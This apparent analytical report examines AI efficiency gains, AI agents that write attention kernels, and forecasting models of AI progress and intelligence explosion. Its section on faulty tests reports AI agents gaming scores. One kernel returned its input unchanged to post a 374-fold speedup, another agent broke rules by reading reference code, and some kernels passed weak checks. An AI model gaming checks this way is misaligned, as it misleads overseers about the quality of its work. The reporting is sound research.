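Prices can also change without any change in costs. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. Semafor's *AI price war begins* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was considering price cuts, and that Anthropic's Fable cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4. In September, Fortune (2026) described tokens as starting to be priced like a commodity, with labs forced to cut prices. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article added that investors may be subsidising users by covering AI companies' losses. Comparing open-weight models reduces these effects but can't eliminate them.

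New models usually combine several improvements, which makes their effects hard to separate. Besides having a smaller cache, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion active parameters during decoding, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro. Its base model still performs about as well as V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, which DeepSeek attributes partly to better training data. A lower price for the same score would reflect all of these changes.

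Benchmarks such as GPQA are a poor test of attention efficiency because the questions are short and the answers rarely approach the lengths at which sparse attention saves the most. Providers also tend to charge a flat price per token up to some length, so the price of a short question partly reflects the average cost of serving all users. To measure attention's contribution, researchers would need to serve two versions of a model that differ only in attention, on the same chips and with the same mix of requests.

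### Longer context windows

More efficient attention should have a clearer effect on how much text models accept and what providers charge to process it. The longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023, according to Epoch AI's data. In May 2023, Google's PaLM 2 accepted 8,000 tokens. A year later, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 2 million, and in April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Scout accepted 10 million.

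Context windows then stopped growing, at least among leading models. At 30-fold a year, Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2 million tokens would have become 60 million by May 2025 and 1.8 billion a year later. In *Understanding AI's 17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Kai Williams gave an 80% chance that leading models' context windows would stay around one million tokens. This looks correct so far, since *Beyond Context Length* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 among the models that support up to a million.

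Long prompts have become cheaper. Willison noted in March 2026 that Anthropic had stopped charging extra for long prompts on two models with million-token context windows. Google still charged more above 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI above 272,000 for GPT-5.4. More efficient attention may have made Anthropic's change possible, but it could also have been a response to competition.

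### How much of the context models can use

A limit of a million tokens only means that the software can process that many. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes this limit from a model's abilities to retrieve facts, combine information and reason over several steps, each of which can fail at a different length.

Epoch AI estimated the input length at which models still reach 80% accuracy on two long-context benchmarks. The table compares this length with the advertised context window.

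| Model | Date | Context window | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,400 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 |

The model with the longest context window had the shortest usable length. Epoch AI estimates that usable length among top models grew more than 250-fold in nine months. If we compare only the best model at the start of that period, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the best at the end, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the increase is about 130-fold. Even by that measure, usable length grew far faster than context windows did.

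Reasoning, in which a model writes more text to reach its answer, seems to have done much to help models use longer inputs. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled "8k", presumably because it could use 8,000 tokens for reasoning, reached 80% accuracy with inputs of 11,200 tokens, compared with 2,300 for the ordinary version. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the corresponding input length rose from 18,400 to 142,000 tokens with reasoning.

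More recent tests are harder, and their results are mixed. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' scores fell by a similar amount each time the length doubled. Beyond that, some models declined gradually and others suddenly got much worse. Reasoning models scored higher at every length and lost a smaller share of their performance as the texts got longer.

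A task's difficulty can matter as much as its length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. Several leading models did well on the easier versions, but the performance of all models collapsed as difficulty increased. Similarly, *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes the retrieval benchmark RULER as largely solved by leading models but reports that they still have room to improve on OOLONG, which requires them to combine information from a whole document.

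Some models have trouble with much shorter texts. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model built to choose from a limited set of answers. All three lost accuracy on the LongBench benchmark beyond 16,000 tokens, and Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. The longer LongBench examples may also have been harder in other ways. On another test, which placed the relevant sentence at different points in the text, all three did worst when it was near the middle.

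### Enabling new abilities or lowering their cost

Byrnes didn't quantify the value of long-context methods, which is hard to express as a compute multiplier. A multiplier compares two ways of reaching the same result, so it doesn't apply to a task that was previously impossible. If an agent needs 500,000 tokens in context and its model can hold only 128,000, a pretraining run ten times larger won't make the rest fit.

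According to Epoch AI's essay, a model with a much longer context might learn on the job by keeping a record of its work there, without any change to its weights. A million tokens of screenshots cover about half an hour, and 10 billion cover about eight months. The essay estimates that a year of reading and thinking, stored only as text, might take 35 million tokens. That record would fill 13.6 TB at DeepSeek-V1's 389,120 bytes per token, but only 31 GB at V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes, which would fit on one H100. Memory would then no longer be the obstacle, but V4.1-Flash accepts only a million tokens, and current models often use even that many poorly.

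There is also evidence that these methods mainly lower costs. According to the essay, Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take in 10 million tokens but didn't release it because it was too expensive to run. The ability already existed, and cheaper attention would have changed who could use it. Similarly, a rich enough user could have paid for long chains of reasoning with full attention.

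If AI progress came mostly from spending more on each task, it should slow down once researchers exclude expensive runs. Gundlach and colleagues found such a slowdown on GPQA Diamond, where scores improved about half as fast at a fixed cost, but they found much smaller effects in mathematics and programming. Redwood Research found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled about every three months, even under strict cost limits. That result may be too favourable, because AI systems may be more likely to succeed on the cheaper tasks at any given length.

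For a single answer, more efficient attention mostly just saves money, but in training it may also make models more capable. A developer with a fixed budget who can generate rollouts at a tenth of the cost can train on ten times as many, or on much longer ones, and the resulting model may be able to do things that no user could have bought before. The developer also needs suitable tasks and a reliable way to score the results. A model may gain little from a long context that it hasn't learned to use, as with Llama 4 Scout and its 10-million-token window.

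## AI systems that write attention kernels

Engineers needed months to adapt FlashAttention and cuDNN to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. AI agents can now do much of this work, because kernels are unusually easy to check. A kernel's output should match that of a slow, simple program on the same inputs, apart from rounding, and a timer shows whether it is faster. Each attempt also takes little time or money. In one project described below, an agent tried a new idea about every 20 minutes, and in another, each attempt cost about $5 in model usage. Testing a new model architecture, by contrast, can require training models of several sizes.

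Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an early system of this kind. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators run and score the new versions, and a database of the best programs supplies the starting points for the next proposals. AlphaEvolve made one FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster than Google's existing code, though the paper did not compare it with cuDNN. It also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, Google's main family of models, which made that kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken only about 5% of the training time.

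### AVO's search loop

NVIDIA's AVO, from March 2026, leaves more decisions to the AI. In AlphaEvolve, fixed code chooses which earlier programs to build on and when to test new ones. In AVO, a coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 decides both. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, ran it for seven days on the forward pass of attention on a B200. A typical round went like this:

1. The agent reads earlier versions of the kernel and their scores, along with NVIDIA's programming guides and the source code of FlashAttention-4.
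2. It chooses a change and edits the code.
3. It compiles the kernel and compares the output with that of a reference program. A kernel with wrong output scores zero, however fast it is.
4. It times the kernel on texts of 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, with and without a causal mask.
5. If the kernel is wrong or slower than before, the agent looks for the cause, often with a profiler (a tool that shows where the chip is waiting), and tries again.
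6. It saves the kernel as a new version only if the output is correct and the score at least equals the best so far.

One of these changes reallocated the chip's registers. Version 32 of the kernel divided them as FlashAttention-4 does, with 192 for each of the eight warps that compute the softmax, 80 for each of the four that rescale the output, and 48 for each of the other four. Profiling showed that the rescaling warps were running out of registers and moving numbers to slower memory, while the softmax warps had registers to spare. The agent changed the split to 184, 88 and 56, keeping the total at 2,048, and attention without a causal mask became 2.1% faster.

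The largest gain the team analysed came from removing a check on whether the running output needed rescaling. An earlier version of the kernel skipped the multiplication when it didn't, but the check made threads wait for one another, which took more time than skipping saved. The agent removed the check for tiles without masking, where the kernel now always multiplies, by 1 if no correction is needed. Together with a faster memory operation that this made possible, the change sped up attention by 8.1% without a causal mask and 1.6% with one.

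The agent explored more than 500 ideas in the seven days and saved 40 versions. It also needed a supervisor, an automatic process that reviews the search when it stalls and suggests new directions. In separate 24-hour runs on a decoding kernel, AVO reached 18.4 microseconds with the supervisor and 34.6 without it. Removing the guides and reference code raised the time only to 18.8 microseconds.

### Results against the best available kernels

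AVO's best kernel reached 1,668 TFLOP/s, or 74% of the B200's peak, compared with 1,613 for FlashAttention-4's best published result. With a causal mask, it was 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4–3.5% faster than version 9.19.1 of cuDNN. Without the mask, it beat cuDNN by about 2% on long texts and roughly tied it on short ones.

The agent had tuned the kernel on these same eight cases, so the AVO team also tested it on 80 combinations of text length, batch size and masking. On average, the kernel was 3% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 10% faster than cuDNN, though cuDNN was faster on 12 of the 80. The agent needed only another 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention.

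The wider test also changed which baseline was harder to beat. Schambach, Biehl and Thelin (2026) found a similar pattern in models that process tables of data, in *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models*. On a B200, FlashAttention-4 was faster for some shapes and cuDNN for others. They also sped up one such model by an average of 7.4% on an H100 just by choosing the fastest existing kernel for each shape. An AI-written kernel should therefore be measured against the fastest existing kernel for each shape, since a developer could get part of the gain over any single library by switching between libraries.

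*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) makes this comparison for KernelSeek, an agent that a person steers with short questions. KernelSeek wrote one attention kernel for the H200 and another for the B200. The table gives the kernels' average speed relative to three baselines.

| Baseline | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| The FlashAttention version for that chip | 1.16 | 1.46 |
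| Fastest open-source kernel in each case | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| Fastest available kernel, including cuDNN | 1.10 | 1.07 |

On the B200, most of the gain disappears once cuDNN is included in the comparison. cuDNN was the fastest baseline in 92 of the 124 cases, and KernelSeek's kernel was slower than the best alternative in 61 of them. Its average speedup is above 1 because it was much faster on unusual cases, many of them so short that the overhead of starting a kernel matters.

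The same team had first built an agent that worked without human help and received documentation, summaries of profiler output and notes on past attempts. After 62 hours it had reached only half the speed of FlashAttention-3, and almost all of its progress had come in the first 35 of 133 steps. KernelSeek reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 on the same tests, with 40 messages from a person. One of its larger gains came after the agent examined the code around the kernel and found that the program was filling an array before every call. The agent could have measured this at any time but had been looking only at the kernel. The comparison uses one run of each system, and KernelSeek started with the advantage of two days of earlier work.

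More capable models may need less guidance. In *JustGoal* (October 2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues gave a general-purpose coding agent little more than the goal of measuring an existing kernel and then writing one at least 1.2 times as fast, without looking at the original's code. The agent, which mostly used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, beat the best open-source library on 8 of 10 operations. For attention, its backward kernels were 1.14 times as fast as FlashAttention-4, but its forward kernels were only 0.77 times as fast as the best open-source ones.

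The team also gave three models the same instructions on 12 tasks, including the backward pass of attention. The resulting kernels averaged 0.51 times the speed of the reference kernels with Claude Opus 4.8, 0.67 times with Opus 5 and 1.18 times with Fable 5.1. The approach worked less well when one session had to cover every input shape for an operation, and the average fell to 0.71 times even with Fable 5.1.

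### Faulty tests and weak baselines

An agent that optimises a score will also exploit mistakes in how the score is calculated. *JustGoal* describes a case from another benchmark in which GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The benchmark recorded a 374-fold speedup, but for input shapes that appeared in the test, the kernel returned its input unchanged, which is correct only if no number is negative.

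Ordinary errors are harder to notice. The JustGoal agents wrote their own correctness checks, and the researchers then tested the finished kernels independently. On the seven operations outside the main comparison, 4 of 7 kernels from Opus 5 and 22 of 26 from Fable 5.1 passed. The others gave inaccurate results, left out part of the output, or failed to build or run. In the comparison of models, one agent using Opus 4.8 broke the rules by reading the reference code.

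In one KernelSeek run, the kernel passed all 40 tests, and the agent considered it finished. When Oliaro and colleagues added the full set of tests for the operation, the kernel passed only 52 of 58, and some outputs were wrong by a factor of 495. Because of timing noise, their earlier agent declared a new best kernel that was byte-for-byte identical to one from eight steps before. The program had timed the same code 54 times, and one measurement happened to be fast enough to count as an improvement.

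A kernel can also run faster by calculating less precisely. *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent plans a kernel's design and another writes the code. Its kernel for attention's backward pass was 0.6% faster than the expert version. Without the planning template, the system produced a kernel that was 16.2% faster but used lower precision internally. That kernel passed the test of output errors, but the test doesn't show whether the extra rounding would matter over a long training run.

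ForgeKernel's headline gain of 10% also depends on the choice of baselines. Across 22 comparisons with expert libraries, its kernels were only 1.6% faster on average, even though the researchers chose the best run for each. Across seven comparisons with kernels from other AI systems, they were 39.4% faster. Those seven comparisons account for nearly 90% of the combined gain on a log scale.

AI-written kernels bring much larger speedups where experts have done less tuning. AVO's code was up to 4.1 times as fast as an open-source library for Gated DeltaNet, the linear attention method in Alibaba's Qwen models, but only about 5% faster than an NVIDIA library for an attention operation used in protein prediction.

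### Faster adaptation to new chips

The strongest argument for automated kernel writing is that it could shorten the time developers spend using a new chip inefficiently. On the B200, for example, FlashAttention-4 was 3.6 times as fast as FlashAttention-2. If an agent can write a good replacement kernel in days, developers don't have to wait months for experts to write one.

AVO is imperfect evidence for this, because its agent could read FlashAttention-4's source code and so started with many of the experts' solutions. JustGoal is a better test, because its agent could run the reference kernel but not read it, though the model may have learned about FlashAttention-4 in training. In one case, the agent took four hours to write a backward kernel that was 1.27 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. Its forward kernels were slower than the best open-source ones, but a kernel running at 0.77 times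 the speed of FlashAttention-4 would still be about 2.8 times as fast as FlashAttention-2, if both comparisons hold for the same inputs.

Suppose attention takes 30% of the time in a training run on a new chip. A kernel that doubled the speed of attention would make the whole run about 1.18 times as fast. A company that got the kernel after one week instead of six months could do about 8% more training in the chip's first year. After that, the advantage would disappear, because the company would have had an equally good kernel anyway. It could gain again with the next generation of chips.

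### Limits on self-acceleration

Faster kernels could in principle contribute to self-accelerating progress, in which AI makes training cheaper, which leads to better AI that finds further savings. Models have clearly become better at writing kernels, but the kernels they write do much less to improve the models.

The hardware limits how much faster agents can make these kernels. With a practical ceiling of 80–85% utilisation, a perfect successor to AVO's kernel could be only 8–15% faster on the same chip at the same precision. Within that limit, agents can improve on their own work. *ForgeKernel* tested this by making each finished kernel the target for the next run. For one type of grouped-query attention, the first run beat the expert kernel by 0.3%, the second improved on the first by 9.9%, and the third added 4.2%.

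The other reason is that attention is only part of a workload's computation. The table applies Amdahl's law to the reported speedups, assuming they hold for all the attention in a workload.

| Attention speedup | Overall speedup if attention takes 10% of the time | Overall speedup if attention takes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (AVO's best against cuDNN) | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 7% (KernelSeek's average on the B200) | 0.7% | 4.1% |
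| 10.5% (AVO's best against FlashAttention-4) | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 32.5% (AlphaEvolve's best) | 2.5% | 17% |

AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time saved Google a lot of money, but it is small compared with progress from other sources. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the lower of the estimates discussed earlier, they improve by 1% about every three days. Exact kernels also have a compute-equivalent gain of 1, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

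Automated kernel writing could have a larger indirect effect on research into new architectures. A new form of attention may look slow only because nobody has written a good kernel for it, and few researchers can spend months writing one before knowing whether the idea works. The large gains on Gated DeltaNet suggest agents could remove much of this obstacle. Any resulting improvement in learning would count as algorithmic progress in the usual sense, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

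Google had results from AlphaEvolve in use by 2024, so its pace of progress is a useful check on whether such tools speed up AI development. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI development had not sped up significantly. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of model capabilities was rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

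Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true, since AI might be doing more of the research while further improvements become harder to find, keeping the overall rate steady. The situation may also have changed between the two statements. Neither separates work on kernels from other research, so they are of little use for estimating the contribution of faster kernels.

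## How forecasting models use efficiency gains

Forecasting models turn gains in efficiency into dates. Most quantitative forecasts of advanced AI use some version of two equations:

effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency

capability = F(effective compute)

F is a rising function, which forecasters either assume or fit to benchmark results. If physical compute grows g-fold a year and efficiency a-fold, effective compute grows by a factor of g × a. The time it takes to rise by a factor of G is:

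years = log G / log(g × a)

### A 1,000-fold rise in effective compute

Suppose a milestone requires 1,000 times today's effective compute and physical compute grows 4-fold a year, close to its past trend. The table shows how long it would take to reach the milestone at different rates of algorithmic progress, and how much time a one-off 1.3-fold gain from a better kernel would save.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to a 1,000-fold rise | Time saved by the kernel |
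|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6-fold | 3.9 years | 7.6 weeks |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 2.8 years | 5.5 weeks |
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 2.2 years | 4.3 weeks |
| 10-fold | 40-fold | 1.9 years | 3.7 weeks |

Published estimates of the yearly rate of progress run from about 3-fold to 20-fold, and the difference between 3-fold and 10-fold alone moves the milestone's forecast date by 11 months. The kernel moves the date by one or two months at most, because its gain comes only once. If engineers found another 1.3-fold gain every year on top of 3-fold progress, the milestone would arrive about three months earlier.

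A 1.3-fold gain is also large for a kernel because it has to apply to the whole training run. Replacing plain attention with a fused kernel gave a similar gain in the 8-billion-parameter example at 8,192 tokens. If attention took 10% of the training time, the best AI-written kernel's lead over cuDNN would bring the milestone forward by about half a day.

Even these small effects may be overestimated. If the forecaster took the 4-fold growth rate from past training FLOPs, that rate already includes the extra FLOPs that better kernels made affordable.

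### Models with a fixed compute target

The calculation above suits models that set a target for effective compute in advance. The best-known comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. Its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was around 2050. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho cites blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress.

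Errors in the estimated rate of efficiency progress matter more when the target is further away. For a billion-fold rise in effective compute, the forecast is 11.6 years if efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year and 8.3 years if it improves 3-fold.

Later models let the rate of algorithmic progress change as AI takes over research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, that still use Cotra's kind of target. Both split AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. The share of automated tasks, the compute for running AI workers and the compute for experiments determine how much research gets done. A growth equation converts that research into efficiency gains, which raise effective compute and automate more tasks.

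The Full Takeoff Model originally predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's settings. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than expected, and updating the model with newer data on them moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings.

### Time horizons and a slowdown in compute

Newer forecasting models often use a trend in measured AI capabilities instead of a comparison with the human brain. The most common choice is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically need for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

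Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations, where Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for research experiments:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A larger β means that further improvements get harder to find more quickly as efficiency rises. A larger λ means that extra experiment compute buys more progress. Dividing the second equation by A shows that efficiency grows at a steady rate only if A^β and E^λ grow equally fast. On a log scale, the growth of A is therefore λ/β times the growth of E. If training and experiment compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth of efficiency, and the forecast becomes:

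future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

The yearly rate of algorithmic progress cancels out of the forecast. A higher estimate implies that effective compute will grow faster, but also that it grew faster in the past, so each doubling of the horizon must have required a larger increase in effective compute. A seven-month doubling took 4.3 times as much effective compute if the yearly growth was 12-fold, and 8.6 times as much if it was 40-fold. In both cases, the next doubling takes another seven months if nothing changes.

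The rate matters again if compute growth slows while algorithmic progress continues. In the table, the doubling time starts at seven months, and compute growth falls from 4-fold to 2-fold a year.

| Assumption about efficiency | New doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing 10-fold a year | 8.6 months |
| Keeps growing 3-fold a year | 9.7 months |
| Slows along with compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model | 14 months |

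Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but use nearly the same algorithms. In each family, the horizon rose roughly linearly with compute on log scales, and one shared slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Adjusting for how well each model's size matched its amount of training data raised this to 95%. The researchers don't consider two families decisive, and the unadjusted lines flattened somewhat at the highest compute levels.

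In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. Using those projections, the model forecasts that AI that can do month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that AI that can do them 80% of the time will arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

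Whitfill and colleagues do not include a separate term for better kernels in their forecast. They convert spending into FLOPs using guesses about chips, prices and utilisation, and they assume that FLOPs per dollar will keep improving at the past rate. To the extent that their utilisation estimates reflect gains from earlier kernels, the forecast already includes future gains of the same size.

### The AI Futures Model

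The AI Futures Project's model also extrapolates capabilities, but it lets AI speed up research. With S for algorithmic efficiency, its core equations are roughly:

effective compute = training compute × S

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and the compute available for experiments. Better AI improves both taste and coding, which makes S grow faster.

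The main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The December 2025 version set the effective compute needed for this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons. That made the forecast date very sensitive to whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this one of the model's 33 parameters could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

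In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways to set the target, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the speedup method extrapolates the speedup minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that the present speedup is 2, that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. The speedup minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This calculation doesn't use a rate of algorithmic progress. In the full model, all three methods gave similar dates.

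The same update corrected an inconsistency between the growth rates the model used for the past and the future. The model had assumed that research was still progressing only as fast as humans would manage without AI, so it underestimated how much effective compute had produced recent gains in capability. It then projected those gains forward using the faster growth that AI assistance allows, and so would have predicted milestones too early.

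The update also accounted for the time it takes to train a new model before a better algorithm becomes useful, which made very fast progress less likely. An exact attention kernel avoids this delay because developers can use it with an existing model.

### Returns to research and the threshold of 1

Davidson and others argue that AI could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Whether this is possible depends on the returns to software research, r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

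Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research it does per month. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, but the research also goes twice as fast, so the time stays the same. In general, each doubling takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
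|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 0.75 | 6 months | 7.6 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

If r is above 1, progress accelerates until it approaches some physical limit, and if r is below 1, progress slows down unless the company adds chips. Published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

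The AI Futures Model has a similar threshold for research taste. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, improvements in taste alone can accelerate progress when m is greater than β. Under one set of parameters from forecaster Eli Lifland, the chance of this was 38%. Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes that only experiment compute drives algorithmic progress and that smarter AI can't produce more of it, which rules out an explosion.

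### Compute and data as bottlenecks

Ho points out two errors in existing estimates of r that work in opposite directions. One is that many estimates assume efficiency grows 3-fold a year, while he now thinks 10-fold is closer. Since r compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort on a log scale, correcting this should multiply r by log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1. Ho himself expects r to increase several-fold.

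The other error is to credit researchers with all of the gain, when much of it may have come from using scale-dependent innovations in larger training runs. During a software intelligence explosion, training compute would hardly grow. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) generally argues for acceleration but concedes this point. If algorithms would improve only half as fast without growth in training compute, r would be half as large, which could plausibly prevent an explosion. The first correction raises an initial estimate of r from 1.2 to 2.5, and the second lowers it to about 1.3. Both corrections are so uncertain that r could easily be above or below 1.

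Ho sees two ways around this bottleneck. AI researchers might find new methods that work much better at large scale, or many that help at every scale. He suspects both are hard, since human researchers would otherwise have found more such methods, but he doesn't rule out that a huge workforce of AI researchers could succeed.

If most progress comes from better data, growth in training compute matters less. For example, a company might improve its models by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. So far, developers have mostly obtained better data by filtering human-written text or paying experts to produce more. But once AI is better than those experts, it will have to create better data than any that exists, which takes more work. AI also learned today's methods from millions of human-written articles and programs, but no such collection will exist for the methods it invents.

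Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion without stopping it, and would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. It argues that they slow progress by about the same factor at every stage. If every doubling in the table's last row took 50% longer, the times would be 9, 6.4 and 4.5 months, and progress would still accelerate. The argument fails if that factor grows. For example, r would be lower if each improvement in data needed disproportionately more AI effort than the last.

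Experiments also need compute, and extra researchers can't supply it. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Researchers therefore have to run tests that use a lot of compute before they know what works. Exact kernels are an exception because they take almost no compute to develop, as Peter Barnett's 2025 study found for FlashAttention. A company short of compute for experiments could still improve its kernels, although utilisation limits how much it would gain.

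A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much compute limits research today. Asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, researchers gave median answers of 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Their willingness to lose more staff than compute suggests that compute is the scarcer of the two. An appendix to Whitfill and colleagues' paper offers a way to put a number on this, with L for research labour:

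research input = E^(1 − α) × L^α

If losing 30% of E is as bad as losing 40% of L, α is about 0.41. Doubling the number of researchers without adding compute would then increase research input by only about a third. This is a crude estimate based on two hypothetical questions. Lifland expects that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would shift to research that needs less compute, which would make compute less of a bottleneck than it looks now.

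### Running more AI researchers on the same chips

More efficient attention could affect these models in another way, by making AI researchers cheaper to run. Suppose a smaller KV cache lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. The models treat this saving very differently:

| Model | Where the saving enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Nowhere, because only training efficiency counts | No change |
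| Whitfill and colleagues, main version | Nowhere, because only experiment compute drives research | No change, unless the company uses the saving to free chips for experiments |
| Whitfill and colleagues, with labour | Research labour, if AI researchers count as labour | A third more research input |
| Full Takeoff Model and GATE | Compute for running AI workers | More research on the tasks that AI can already do |
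| AI Futures Model | Coding labour | Faster experiments, until experiment compute runs short |
| Simple model with r | Research effort | Research twice as fast, with r unchanged |

In the version with labour, efficiency would eventually rise by a third if λ/β is 1. At 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute, that increase brings a milestone forward by about six weeks, much like the kernel in the earlier example. In the simple model, every later doubling takes half as long, but a one-off saving can't make a slowing process accelerate.

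A continuing fall in inference costs could contribute to an intelligence explosion, because the number of AI researchers would keep growing even if each stayed equally capable. Ho notes that this depends on inference efficiency, which estimates of training efficiency don't measure. An innovation with a compute-equivalent gain of 1 could therefore still contribute. But smaller caches can't increase the number of researchers indefinitely, because the chips eventually run out of arithmetic capacity.

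AI could also find more of these savings itself, but this work isn't yet fully automated. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, compared with 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs.

### METR's time horizon since 2025

Measured capabilities have recently improved faster than older forecasting models assumed. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that growth in METR's time horizon had sped up, and that it was roughly two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research.

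In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon can grow twice as fast only if compute growth rises from 4-fold to 16-fold a year. Evidence from at least one company counts against compute growth as the explanation for faster progress. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

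The report changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. None of their reasons for the change involves a new estimate of any particular algorithm's efficiency gains.

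The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

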